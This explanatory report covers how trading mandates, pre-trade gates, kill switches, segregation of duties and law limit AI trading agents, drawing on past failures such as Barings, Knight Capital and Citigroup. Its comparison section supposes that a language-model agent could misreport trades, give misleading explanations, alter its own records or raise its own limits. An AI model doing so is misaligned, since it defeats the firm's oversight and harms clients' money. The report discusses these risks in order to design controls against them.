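# Mandates for AI-run trading desks: how delegated trading authority is limited, enforced and checked

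## What is a trading mandate, and how much authority do AI systems hold today?

A trading mandate is a written statement of what a trader or trading desk may do with someone else's money. It sets out which instruments the desk may buy and sell, how much risk it may take and for what purpose, and what it must do when it reaches a limit. Banks, asset managers and hedge funds write mandates because the people who own the money, the people who are responsible for it and the people who place the orders are usually different people, often in different firms.

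For most of the history of finance, human traders held this delegated authority. Software now does much of the work, and some firms and private investors let an AI system pick the trades too. An AI trading agent is an AI system that chooses trades and can send orders. A system that only supplies forecasts or advice is not an AI trading agent, however sophisticated it is.

Discussions of AI in trading often fail to distinguish three very different kinds of software. A conventional trading algorithm follows rules that a programmer wrote, for example to sell a block of shares in equal slices between ten and four o'clock. A trained portfolio policy is a model that has learned from market data which positions to take in which conditions, often by trial and reward in a simulated market (reinforcement learning). A language-model agent is a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, that has been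 given plain-language instructions as well as tools for reading data and sending orders. These systems fail in different ways, so a good record for one is weak evidence about the others.

### From the investor to the trader

A pension fund might give an asset manager $500 million to invest in shares. The industry calls an outside investor like the fund an allocator. The two sign an agreement that lets the manager trade without asking the fund each time, under guidelines that might allow only listed shares, ban borrowing, and limit any one company to 5% of the money. This gives the manager delegated authority, which is the power to trade within limits, but the fund's trustees remain answerable to the pensioners for how the manager uses it. The manager is likewise answerable to the fund for its own staff.

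The manager sets tighter limits internally. Its risk committee, which approves risk limits and reviews how the desks use them, might set a limit of 4% per company, so that a rise in one share price does not immediately push the account past the client's 5% limit. The head of the desk might allow an individual trader 2%. On a $500 million account, the limits are $25 million for the client, $20 million for the committee and $10 million for the trader.

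The committee also limits the risk of the whole portfolio, commonly through value at risk (VaR), the loss that the portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. A one-day VaR of $12 million at the 1% level means the desk expects to lose more than $12 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two to three days a year. VaR does not measure how large the losses on those days will be, so committees usually add limits on losses and on single positions.

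A bank that trades with its own money has no allocator, so the chain of authority starts with the board, which decides how much of the shareholders' capital the trading business may put at risk. The rest of the chain is much the same as before.

Banks check each step through an arrangement they call the three lines of defence. First, the trader and the head of the desk monitor their own positions against the limits during the day. Second, risk and compliance staff, who report to someone outside the trading business, measure the positions independently and can tell the desk to cut them. Third, internal audit, which reports to the board, checks less often whether the traders and the risk staff followed the firm's rules. The arrangement rests on a rarely written assumption that the trader is a person whom the others can question, discipline or dismiss.

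### One order, from decision to settlement

Suppose a trader at the asset manager wants to buy 100,000 shares of a company at about $80 each, an $8 million purchase of a stock the account does not yet hold. The trader enters the order in the firm's order management system, which records the account, the stock, the quantity, the highest acceptable price and the name of the person who made the decision.

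Before the order leaves the firm, software called a pre-trade gate checks it against the limits and accepts or rejects it. Hard limits block an order that would breach them, while soft limits produce a warning that a person may override. The purchase would bring the holding to 1.6% of the account, within the trader's 2% limit, so it passes. The portfolios that satisfy every limit in the mandate at a given moment are called its feasible set, and an order is permissible if the resulting portfolio is still in that set.

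An order for 100,000 shares could move the price if it reached the market all at once, so the trader gives it to an execution algorithm, which might split it into 200 orders of 500 shares and spread them over the day. Brokers and exchanges run their own checks on these orders. If something goes wrong at this stage, the firm needs a kill switch, a control that cancels open orders and stops new ones.

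Each time a small order finds a seller, a trade is made, but the shares and cash change hands later, at settlement. For American shares, this normally happens one business day after the trade. The custodian, a bank that holds the pension fund's assets, receives the shares and pays for them. Operations staff at the manager then compare the custodian's records with their own. A mismatch is often the earliest sign that someone has entered a trade wrongly or hidden one.

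Two kinds of checking continue after settlement. Surveillance is the review of past orders and trades for signs of breaches or misconduct. Risk staff also keep measuring the position, because a portfolio can exceed its limits without any trading. If the share price rises by 30% and the rest of the account is unchanged, the $8 million holding becomes $10.4 million, or 2.07% of the account, which is over the trader's 2% limit. This is a passive breach, meaning one caused by price moves or by money flowing in or out of the account. It would have been an active breach if the trader had exceeded the limit by buying more shares. Mandates commonly treat active breaches more severely and allow some time to correct passive ones.

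### Approval of each order, or a standing mandate

Nobody outside the desk approved that purchase. The trader acted under a standing mandate, which lets a desk trade repeatedly without approval of each order until someone changes the mandate, suspends it or lets it expire. ("Standing mandate" is a descriptive term with no fixed legal meaning.) The alternative is for a person to look at every order and release or refuse it.

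Trading desks have always given human traders standing mandates, so there is precedent for letting an AI system trade without approval of each order. Unlike an AI system, however, a human trader has a job to lose and knows a good deal that the mandate leaves out, such as which trades would embarrass the client. A human trader is also recognisably the same person in June as in January, whereas a firm can replace a model, reword its instructions or give it a new tool overnight without changing the mandate. A standing mandate for an AI system therefore needs change control, the rule that nobody alters a model, prompt, tool or limit without recorded, independent approval.

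Approving each order individually becomes a weaker safeguard as the number of orders grows. If an agent proposes 300 trades in an American trading session of six and a half hours, a reviewer working without a break has 78 seconds for each. Habit also weakens review. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) is an industry body for the wholesale markets in which institutions deal with one another. Its *AI in Trading* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that searches a firm's notes on a client and sends the sales trader a short suggestion about the price to quote. The FMSB worries that the trader may come to rely on the suggestions without applying any judgement.

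Adoni (2026) reports in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* that in June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, considered safeguards that depend on a person reviewing each action unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading. She pointed to kill switches and circuit breakers instead. Her argument is strong for strategies that trade by the second, but much weaker for a fund that plans to hold its shares for years, where an hour's delay makes little difference.

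A customer can easily move from one arrangement to the other. Robinhood, a large American broker for private investors, lets customers connect AI agents to a brokerage account. According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, customers can review what the agent is about to do, but an agent they have told to act without asking can place trades with no confirmation. One sentence in a chat window can therefore create a standing mandate, and that sentence may be the mandate's only written text.

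### Four degrees of AI involvement

"AI trading" covers arrangements that give the system anywhere from no authority to nearly all of it. The table groups these arrangements by what the system does and what people still do.

| Degree | What the AI system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Estimates a price, a trading volume or a risk | Decide whether to trade, and what |
| Recommendation | Proposes a particular trade | Approve or reject the proposal |
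| Execution of a human decision | Chooses the timing, the venue and the size of each slice | Decide what to buy or sell, and how much |
| Choice of trades within limits | Decides what to buy and sell, and sends the orders | Write the limits, watch the results, stop the system |

A system with a higher degree of authority is not always more dangerous. An execution algorithm may send thousands of orders a day that no person sees, yet it has no say in what the account owns. A recommending system cannot send orders, but it may shape the whole portfolio if its reviewer approves whatever arrives. FMSB makes the related point that risk comes from the scope and complexity of the task rather than the AI technique, so a simple model with wide discretion can do more harm than an advanced one that only estimates volumes.

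FMSB sorts current uses in wholesale markets along similar lines. Support tools, which draft research or turn a chat message into a trade ticket, do not interact with the market. Input modules supply forecasts and liquidity measures to a larger trading system, and FMSB found them to be the most commonly cited use of AI in trading. AI can also form part of the system's logic, as in a smart order router, which picks the venue for each order. Autonomous investment strategies, at the far end of the range, would invest, trade and monitor their own performance. FMSB treats them as a longer-term prospect.

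Only the systems in the last row of the table, which choose the trades, need a full mandate. That mandate must cover everything a human trader's mandate does, including what the money is for. A forecasting model needs validation, and an execution algorithm needs limits on price and size.

### Banks and asset managers

In February 2026 FMSB reported that firms in wholesale trading embedded AI in larger electronic trading systems rather than running it as a standalone application, and did not give it full autonomy. The controls on it did not rely on AI, and human traders made the final decision on intervention. FMSB also understood that firms were not using generative AI, which includes language models, in direct trading applications.

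In one of its illustrative cases, a dealer that quotes currency prices to clients uses language models, a trained policy and conventional software, each with a different amount of authority. The language models read news and analysts' reports and reduce them to a signal of market mood. They are slow, so the dealer keeps them several steps away from the market. Statistical models combine that signal with other data to predict prices and client demand. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then adjusts the quotes and the execution of orders, and a gate outside the AI checks every trade against limits on position, size and price.

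FMSB's finding deserves some weight because its members run these systems. But it is an industry body's account of its own members, based on discussions with practitioners, and it does not count firms or systems. The members also have an interest in FMSB's conclusion that, given the existing rules on models and algorithms, there is no clear need for a separate AI framework.

A system that chooses trades all day under a standing mandate, while a person watches and can stop it, is not "fully autonomous" in FMSB's sense. FMSB observed that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions, and quantitative hedge funds have used models to drive their trading for decades. But FMSB did not find a system that works without human supervision, or a language model that deals directly with the market.

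Nine months later, professionals' views had changed little. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reported for the trade publication Risk.net that traders believed the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. Traders have an interest in believing this, but their reasons are plausible, especially in markets such as corporate bonds, where many trades still depend on a conversation between two people who know each other.

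Buy-side bond traders, who work for investors rather than dealers, gave a different reason for caution. Barnes (2026) reports in *Buy-side traders say AI’s promise is tempered by fiduciary responsibility* that speakers at a 2026 summit in Boston, with panellists from Wellington Management, T. Rowe Price and other large managers, embraced automation but warned that obligations to clients must remain the governing constraint.

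Some senior managers are considering how much trading work AI could take over. In Risk.net's *AI could shrink trader roles*, heads of markets at DekaBank and BNP Paribas Asset Management named hedging, the management of risk positions and bond markets as suited to automation. The article quotes one senior decision-maker who wondered whether a desk would rather have eight agents, an AI engineer and a supervising risk manager than ten traders. The question is about the near future and doesn't describe an existing desk.

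Banks have announced many AI agents, but few of them trade. InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* describes "digital employees" at the bank BNY that have their own logins and a human manager who reviews their work. It also reports a JPMorgan research note of 9 July on eight agents, built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, that sort markets into four regimes, including reflation and stagflation, and adjust a portfolio to suit. The note relies on backtests, which replay about two decades of past prices, and the language models may have been trained on text about what happened in those decades.

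According to Finadium's *Evident: banks overpromising and underdelivering on agentic AI*, the research firm Evident found that even banks with agentic tools kept people involved at every step. One executive told Evident that the bank's risk team was already fully occupied with keeping AI away from sensitive data and clients' money. *An agentic bank?*, an October feature by Alexander and Xiao (2026), advised readers to be sceptical of claims about AI adoption, because banks have no clear definition of adoption and no way to measure the return.

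The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, came to a compatible view in April. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* quotes the committee as saying that the system had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI "in a manner that would present systemic risk". The committee expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly".

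### Retail brokers

Private investors have gone further than the banks. On 27 May 2026, Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own AI agents in a test version. The customer funds a separate account and connects an agent that can access only that money. At first, the agent could trade only shares. Robinhood's disclosures state that the agent may place orders without the customer's direct input on each one, and that Robinhood does not supervise or audit the agents (who bears the loss is a legal matter).

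The agent can use only a few functions, which let it look up quotes and holdings, simulate an order to see the warnings it would trigger, place the order, and cancel it. At first, it could make purchases and sell shares already in the account, but it could not sell short. Robinhood's undated product page, *Put institutional power to work*, says that customers review each trade by default but can choose otherwise. It lists "Agent Loops" as a coming feature that would let an agent research and trade continuously or on a schedule.

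By early July, customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts, according to Robinhood figures reported by the technology news site The Information. That is at most about a quarter of one per cent of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers. Many of the account holders were experimenting, and some appeared to use the agents more for research than for trading. The head of ThinkMarkets, a broker that released its own connection for agents in June, told Adoni that most customers used it for analysis, though the trading volume it generated had begun to rise. IG Group and eToro offer similar connections.

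Moomoo, another broker, has offered agentic trading since April. Its American chief executive estimated that agents could execute some 20% of the firm's trading volume by the end of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times. The executive has a product to promote, and the story gives no current figure for comparison.

The same story describes how two customers use agents. A 19-year-old customer of the broker Public has an agent that searches data on options trades for large, aggressive bets, scores them against a list of criteria, and buys when one scores highly enough. He said the account had grown from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months. A Robinhood customer runs three Claude agents from a laptop at home: one looks for promising shares, another checks open positions before the close, and a third writes a weekly report. Neither man reported a major loss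 or a rogue agent. However, people whose experiments went badly are less likely to appear in such a story, and a few good months are little evidence of whether an agent keeps to its instructions.

These customers set something like a mandate for an AI trading agent, but they have no separate risk committee or compliance department. The customer fills both roles and may be at work or asleep while the agent trades. Some investors build their own system instead of using the broker's agent. One of them, a hydrologist with no trading experience who wrote CNA's commentary, took six days to build a system that uses a language model to trade on prediction markets around the clock. It runs unsupervised, with only the limits its builder thought to include.

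### Hedge funds that let a model choose

Among professional investors, the strongest claim of AI authority comes from Abundance, a Californian hedge fund started by Instacart co-founder Apoorva Mehta. Thousands of AI agents there look for ideas, research them, pick shares to bet on and against, size each bet and execute trades, according to *Hedge Fund Launched By Instacart Co-Founder Has AI Call Shots*, a Bloomberg report carried by News India Times. Mehta said in an interview that AI alone already runs some of the firm's stock-picking strategies, and that people will have some involvement in others now being prepared.

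No source outside the company confirms this description, but if it is accurate, Abundance has language-model agents at the last of the four degrees, a degree FMSB did not see among its members. Mehta also said the fund had beaten several indexes but declined to name them. The firm mostly trades its own capital, so allocators have largely not yet had to decide whether its mandates are good enough.

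In *Lumenai to Launch First Fully Agentic AI Hedge Fund* (2026), Lumenai Investments, an investment manager in Connecticut, announced a fund with AI agents "serving as decision-makers" and people handling only governance, risk supervision and strategy. The press release, dated 24 April, gave a start date of around 1 June and noted that the fund had no operating history, so it is evidence only of a plan.

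Poesis, founded by a former Capital Group partner and a former head of machine learning at Goldman Sachs, has chosen the more cautious arrangement. Its strategy, AI Clarity, invests in 80 to 100 large American companies and aims to hold them for about three years. AI agents do the research, propose trades and help with timing, but the investment team sets the risk framework and approves every trade before execution (HedgeCo.Net, 2026, *Goldman Sachs and Capital Group Veterans Will Open Poesis’s AI-Run Equity Strategy*). On the scale above, this is recommendation, although the headline calls the strategy "AI-run".

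Poesis also ran a week-long experiment in which teams of agents had full autonomy over two strategies: a long-term one in the manner of Warren Buffett and a fast one that aimed to be neutral to the market's direction. Both stayed within their mandates, according to The Insider's *Бывшие управляющие Capital Group и Goldman Sachs запускают хедж-фонд*, a Russian-language account of a Bloomberg report. But a strategy that holds shares for years may barely trade in a week, and calm markets seldom bring a portfolio near its limits. The account also does not give the limits, so a reader cannot tell how hard they were to keep.

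The founders have traded the AI Clarity strategy with their own money since August 2026. They plan to admit outside investors in early 2027, when people will still approve each trade.

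## What have past trading failures shown about supervising delegated authority?

Official inquiries and enforcement orders describe in detail how limits on traders have failed. Six cases between 1995 and 2025 are particularly useful for anyone drafting a mandate, though none involves a language-model agent. The Barings, Société Générale and JPMorgan cases involved human traders, and the Knight Capital and Citigroup cases involved conventional trading algorithms. The models at Two Sigma, a hedge fund, come closest to a trained portfolio policy.

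### Barings

Nick Leeson was the head trader at the Singapore subsidiary of Barings, a London merchant bank more than two centuries old. He dealt in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date. His job was to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Japanese exchanges by buying a contract on one and selling the same contract on the other. The two sides of such a trade cancel out, so the subsidiary should have had almost nothing at stake if the market rose or fell. Instead, Leeson made enormous bets on which way the market would move and hid the losses in an account numbered 88888.

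Leeson could hide them because he also kept the records. Finance Train's *Barings Bank* notes that the bank left him in charge of both the front office, which trades, and the back office, which records, confirms and settles the trades. Banks call the separation of these jobs segregation of duties. Without it, a limit on Leeson's positions applied only to the positions he chose to report.

Barings had several chances to discover Nick Leeson's concealed trading. Its internal auditors pointed out in 1994 that he ran both trading and settlement. Its London office also kept sending the Singapore office cash for margin, the deposit an exchange demands against possible losses, in amounts that made no sense for a book of matched trades. When the House of Lords debated the official inquiry, Lord Eatwell listed its first two causes as Leeson's concealed trading and "a total management failure at Barings"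 (Hansard, 1995).

Administrators took over the parent company on 26 February 1995. The loss was £827 million the next day and rose to £927 million once the administrators closed all the positions, according to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*. A quarter of the loss came from one day's trading. The Dutch bank ING bought Barings for £1, and the inquiry told other banks to keep trading and settlement separate.

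### Société Générale

Société Générale had separate trading and operations divisions in 2008 but still lost several times as much as Barings. Jérôme Kerviel's desk in Paris had a €125 million limit on its net position (purchases minus sales). By 18 January 2008, he had bought €49 billion of futures on share indices, nearly 400 times the limit.

In *Mission Green* (2008), Société Générale's own inspectors explained how Kerviel hid the size of his positions. He entered fictitious trades in the opposite direction to his real ones, so the net position looked small. His manager compared the net position with the limit and found nothing wrong. The inspectors counted 947 of these fictitious trades. Kerviel gave many of them a start date well in the future, because the bank would not ask the other party to confirm such a trade until a few days before that date. He cancelled them before the bank asked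 and entered new ones.

According to the Risk.net article *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, Kerviel's trades triggered 93 alerts at the bank, but staff accepted his explanations too readily. The bank did not monitor cancelled trades or nominal positions, which count purchases and sales without offsetting one against the other. In July 2007, the head of the wider trading group learned of two unusual cash borrowings of €500 million each and did nothing. In November, the exchange Eurex wrote to the bank with questions about the trading. Kerviel also declared €25 million of profit for 2007 from trading with the bank's own money, although his permitted strategy had earned only about €3 million.

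Supervision was weakest when Kerviel began to build his largest positions. His desk had no manager between January and April 2007, and in March he signed off the earnings of his main book himself. Segregation of duties also failed. An assistant who reported to the operations division entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The inspectors suspected the assistant of helping Kerviel but left that question to the courts.

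Kerviel has always claimed that his superiors knew what he was doing, which they deny. The French news site Mediapart describes a report that cites the constant alerts as a reason to doubt their denials. If his superiors did know, better alerts would have helped the bank less than managers who would enforce the limit.

Closing the positions took three days and cost €6.4 billion. Kerviel had hidden a €1.5 billion profit from the previous year, so the net loss was €4.9 billion. The French banking commission fined the bank €4 million. International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth* lists biometric security among the remedies. It also reports the inspectors' view that support staff had generally followed their procedures, though these did not require anyone to keep asking until the answers made sense.

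### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

People inside JPMorgan knew that its London traders were breaching risk limits in 2012. The traders worked for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. They ran a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The London office breached its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of that year, according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*. Traders, risk staff and managers all routinely received reports of the breaches, but these did not lead to an in-depth review, according to a passage of the Senate investigators' report quoted by Common Dreams (2013). The bank's regulator also knew of the breaches and raised no concerns at the time, the newspaper Dawn reported.

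One of the limits was on VaR. In January 2012, the office adopted a new VaR model that halved the measured risk overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a digest of the Senate report. For example, a desk with a VaR limit of $12 million and a measured VaR of $15 million must sell. If a new model puts the VaR of the same positions at $7.5 million, the desk is within its limit and can make every position 60% larger.

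People disagree about why this happened. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the bank's own task force blamed operational errors in the new model. The policy organisation Demos argues that the bank rushed the model in to turn off the alarms, without first running it alongside the old one for several months. Both accounts may be partly right, since a desk that needs room under its risk limit has little reason to look for errors that make its risk appear smaller.

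Another limit, on the portfolio's sensitivity to credit markets, was also ineffective. When the position reached about 270% of the permitted amount, the head of the office, Ina Drew, wrote that she had "no memory of this limit" and called it "old and outdated". By 17 April, the position was more than ten times over the limit and had breached it for 71 days. The office had no limit on concentration. One risk model had indicated a possible loss of $6.3 billion, but a risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage".

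JPMorgan's actual loss was at least $6.2 billion, and the Senate investigators concluded that the bank had tried to hide it from regulators and the public (Los Angeles Times, 2013). The bank went back to its old VaR model in May 2012 and paid American and British regulators more than $1 billion in penalties the following year.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares for 45 minutes without anyone having decided that it should. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, reconstructed the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

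Knight's order router split large customer orders into small ones. In 2003, the firm stopped using an old function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Two years later, it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012, technicians installed new code that reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. They missed one of the eight servers, and no written procedure required a second person to check. When orders with the signal reached that server on 1 August, the old code sent small orders continuously because it no longer had a working counter, and 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades.

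Knight had a $2 million gross limit on the account where the unexplained positions piled up, but the firm had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The main monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares bought and $3.15 billion sold short. The net position was only $350 million, but the gross position was $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit.

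Before the market opened, Knight staff received 97 automated emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw the positions grow but could not tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect the router, so the technology team tried to repair it while it was still trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and then those servers began to run Power Peg too.

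Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate live quotes. The firm fixed that system without checking whether similar errors could occur in others. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down when they exceeded their profit and loss limits, but the router had no such control.

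Knight lost more than $460 million on the positions, or roughly $10 million for each minute of trading. It also paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule, which governs brokers' controls on orders. Knight had to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, whether firm-wide limits could block orders automatically, and what staff should do in an emergency.

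### Citigroup

At Citigroup's London broker, a trader made the mistake, and the trading algorithm worked as its designers expected. On 2 May 2022, the trader meant to sell a $58 million basket of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollars, which created a basket worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the value, but a price feed had failed and the software had filled in a price of minus one, so the field showed minus 58 million, which was the expected number. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reports that a pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling, and that the trader overrode all the soft limits with one click. One soft limit, $100 million for a whole basket, had triggered, but its message was at the bottom of the list and read only that the value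 of the basket could not be found.

Hard limits on single stocks stopped $248 billion of the basket. The London desk had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket, although the firm's New York desk had used one since 2013. Further controls rejected or suspended most of the remaining orders, but $1.4 billion of shares were sold across Europe before the trader noticed and, after several attempts, cancelled the rest. This took about 15 minutes.

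Two teams should have noticed the problem first. The team that normally watched the desk's orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. Its staff telephoned colleagues and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling. The second team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the cancellation.

One weak control in the software suspended trading in a stock if its price moved by a set percentage. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because markets were volatile, and nobody reviewed it for two years. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, describes a similar failure in another Citigroup system. Traders there changed a limit on quote size about 985 times in 14 months without the required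 approval, which they did not know they needed.

The authority had warned the firm repeatedly. Internal auditors had also reported in 2020 that managers did not monitor how often traders overrode soft limits. In May 2021, a software bug switched off a check for duplicate orders, and one client's order generated more than a million small ones. The monitoring staff saw nothing because the same check produced their alerts.

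Citigroup lost $48 million on the basket and paid fines of £27.8 million and £33.9 million. It cut the hard limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million, restored the 5% threshold, and added a hard limit of $4 billion per basket. The new basket limit would have stopped the $444 billion order, but on its own it would still allow a basket almost 70 times the size of the one the trader wanted. An independent review found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them.

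### Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager, trades on price forecasts from its models. Each model needed approval before use, but the settings that shaped its forecasts were stored in a database that modellers could change afterwards. According to the SEC's order of January 2025, employees had recognised this weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not fix it until August 2023. Meanwhile, one modeller changed more than a dozen models without approval. The changes made some client funds perform better and others worse.

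Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that were harmed and paid $90 million in penalties. In September 2025, prosecutors charged the modeller, Jian Wu, with fraud and money laundering. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's summary of the accusations, Wu spent part of his pay on a multimillion-dollar Manhattan apartment and, when Two Sigma discovered the changes, made more of them to hide what he had done. These are allegations, not court findings.

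The case shows the risk of relying too heavily on pre-trade gates. The orders came from models the firm had approved, but the breach was that the version it was running differed from the approved one. Nothing in the public record suggests the orders broke a position limit, so a gate that checked size, price and concentration would have had no basis for rejecting them.

### The lessons that carry over

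Segregation of duties also applies to AI traders, but it depends on software permissions as well as reporting lines. A system that chooses trades should not be able to edit the record of its positions, its profits or its own activity. This is easy to arrange for a conventional algorithm or a trained policy, which produces little besides orders. A language-model agent needs more care because a developer may give it general tools for reading and writing files, and it could then both trade and alter the records, as Leeson did.

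A second AI system is only a partial check. The Robinhood customer's three Claude agents look like segregation of duties, but they may well misread the same instruction or data in the same way. Société Générale's assistant had a separate boss and still entered false trades. A checker should therefore use different data and, where possible, a different method. Simple arithmetic on the broker's records is a better check than another model's assessment.

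Reconciliation with outside records works almost the same way for AI agents as for human traders. A fictitious trade has no match in the books of the exchange, the broker or the custodian, whether a person or an AI entered it. An AI agent may also mistakenly report a trade that never happened, for example because it misread an error message. How often a firm needs to check depends on how fast it trades. A nightly comparison is enough for a fund that trades once a week, but at Knight it would have come hours too late. The outside data must also be available when the firm needs it. If a price is missing, the safe response is to block the order, whereas Citigroup's software substituted a number and continued.

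Counting gross as well as net positions matters more for AI traders, because a firm can run the same system in many accounts. Suppose a manager uses one trained policy for 40 clients, and each client's mandate allows $25 million in any one company. The policy could buy $1 billion of one company's shares without breaching any mandate, and it might later try to sell them all in one afternoon. The manager needs a limit on the total across accounts. That total should include unfilled orders, which Knight's position limits left out.

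Changes to limits, models or code caused trouble in four of the six cases. JPMorgan changed how it measured risk, Citigroup's traders changed limits, Knight installed new code on only some of its servers, and Wu changed the models themselves. An AI desk needs change control over retraining and supplier updates as well as its code and limits. Retraining can alter every decision a trained policy makes even if nobody edits the code. The company that supplies a language model may update it without telling the trading firm, or may describe the update as an improvement.

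Knight's missing server is a reason to check which version is running in every account, rather than which version the firm approved. Citigroup's forgotten 15% threshold suggests that any limit relaxed in an emergency should return to its old level on a fixed date unless someone renews the exception. Senior approval is also no substitute for independent approval. According to Mother Jones, JPMorgan's changes were approved all the way up to the chief executive.

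Someone must also have the power to stop trading and be willing to use it. JPMorgan's risk staff had months to act, so their problem was authority rather than time. Knight had much less time, and a ten-minute delay while someone worked out what an alarm meant would have cost it about $100 million. This is a strong argument for limits that stop a fast system automatically and let people decide when to restart it. Slower strategies can rely more on human judgement.

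A kill switch stops new orders but does not remove the positions already in the account. Knight still owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares after its orders stopped, and Société Générale took most of its loss while selling what Kerviel had bought. A mandate for an AI trader should therefore name the person who takes over the portfolio after a stop, and that person must be able to manage it without the AI system.

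### Human and AI traders compared

The table compares a human trader with the three kinds of software on the points that matter most to a supervisor.

| | Human trader | Conventional algorithm | Trained portfolio policy | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What discourages a breach | Pay, career, prosecution | Nothing beyond its written rules | Penalties in training, if the developers included them | Training and instructions, which it may not follow |
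| What can change overnight | Very little | Code and settings | Code, settings and learned parameters | Prompt, tools, data sources and the model itself |
| What its explanation is worth | A useful start, but it may be a lie | Engineers can read the code | Usually there is none in words | It reads well but may not give the real cause |
| How far one error spreads | One person's book | Every account that runs the code | Every account that uses the policy | Every account with that model, possibly at several firms |

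Traders' pay and fear for their careers explain much about the human cases. Kerviel received a bonus of €60,000 for 2006 and asked for €600,000 for 2007. An AI system has no such motive to hide a loss, but a firm also cannot deter it by threatening dismissal. A language model may still misreport its trades for other reasons, and a firm can learn how often only by testing it.

The people who build and manage the system do have these motives. Wu placed no trades himself, but prosecutors say he profited from changing the trading models. On an AI-run desk, developers' pay and access rights deserve the attention that banks used to give to traders, and so does the pay of the manager who decides whether to switch off a profitable system.

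Many banks make traders take two consecutive weeks of leave so that a colleague has to run the book and may find hidden trades. Mandatory leave doesn't apply to software, but a firm could create a similar check by periodically handing the portfolio to a person or a different system.

Other kinds of supervision become easier when a model trades instead of a person. A firm can replay a past day many times, remove the price feed, or enter a basket 7,000 times too large, and watch what the model does. Société Générale had no such way to find out what Kerviel would have done in January 2008 under a lower limit. An algorithm or a trained policy will usually repeat its decisions exactly, while a language-model agent may answer differently each time and so needs many more runs. The results apply to the live desk only if the firm tests the same version it trades with.

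## What does the law require of a firm whose software trades, and who is liable?

The main trading laws of the United States, the European Union and Britain allow software to send orders without a person approving each one. These laws place duties on the firm that runs the software or connects it to the market, and in some cases on individual managers. Software cannot owe a duty or pay a fine, so a firm that lets an AI system run a trading desk keeps the obligations it had when people did the trading.

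Statutes and rules are binding, and a regulator can fine a firm for breaking them. Guidance describes what a supervisor regards as good practice. A firm may depart from it, but a supervisor may later cite the departure as evidence that the firm's controls fell short of a rule. Nearly everything financial regulators have published about AI agents is guidance.

### The American market access rule

The most important American rule for trading software is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that let customers trade through their connection (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, 2010). The SEC applied this rule to Knight Capital.

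*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires two groups of controls. The financial controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they duplicate earlier orders. The regulatory controls must block trades in securities that a customer may not trade, allow only people and accounts the broker has approved to use its trading systems, and send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately.

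Suppose a broker allows a customer $20 million of exposure, and the customer's AI agent already has $14 million of positions and open orders. If the agent tries to buy another $8 million of shares, the broker's system must reject the order, because the total would reach $22 million. This requirement applies whether a person, a conventional algorithm or a language model chose the trade.

These thresholds protect the broker and the market, but they do not replace the investor's own limits. The pension fund in the earlier example has a limit of $25 million per company, while its manager's broker might accept up to $100 million of orders a day from the manager. An order for $40 million of one company's shares would pass the broker's check but breach the fund's limit, and only the manager's own pre-trade gate would catch it.

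The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so neither a customer nor the customer's agent can operate them. There is a narrow exception for some of the regulatory controls. The SEC's staff explained how they read the rule in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which does not bind the SEC itself. According to the National Law Review, the staff accepted that a broker could give specific regulatory controls to a customer that is also a broker, if the customer is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. The staff also allowed brokers to use risk software from independent suppliers.

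A broker that runs its own trading agent controls both the agent and the gate, so the requirement of "direct and exclusive control" does not forbid it to give the agent access to the gate's settings. But the controls must also be "reasonably designed" to limit the broker's exposure, and a limit that the agent can raise for itself would probably fail that test.

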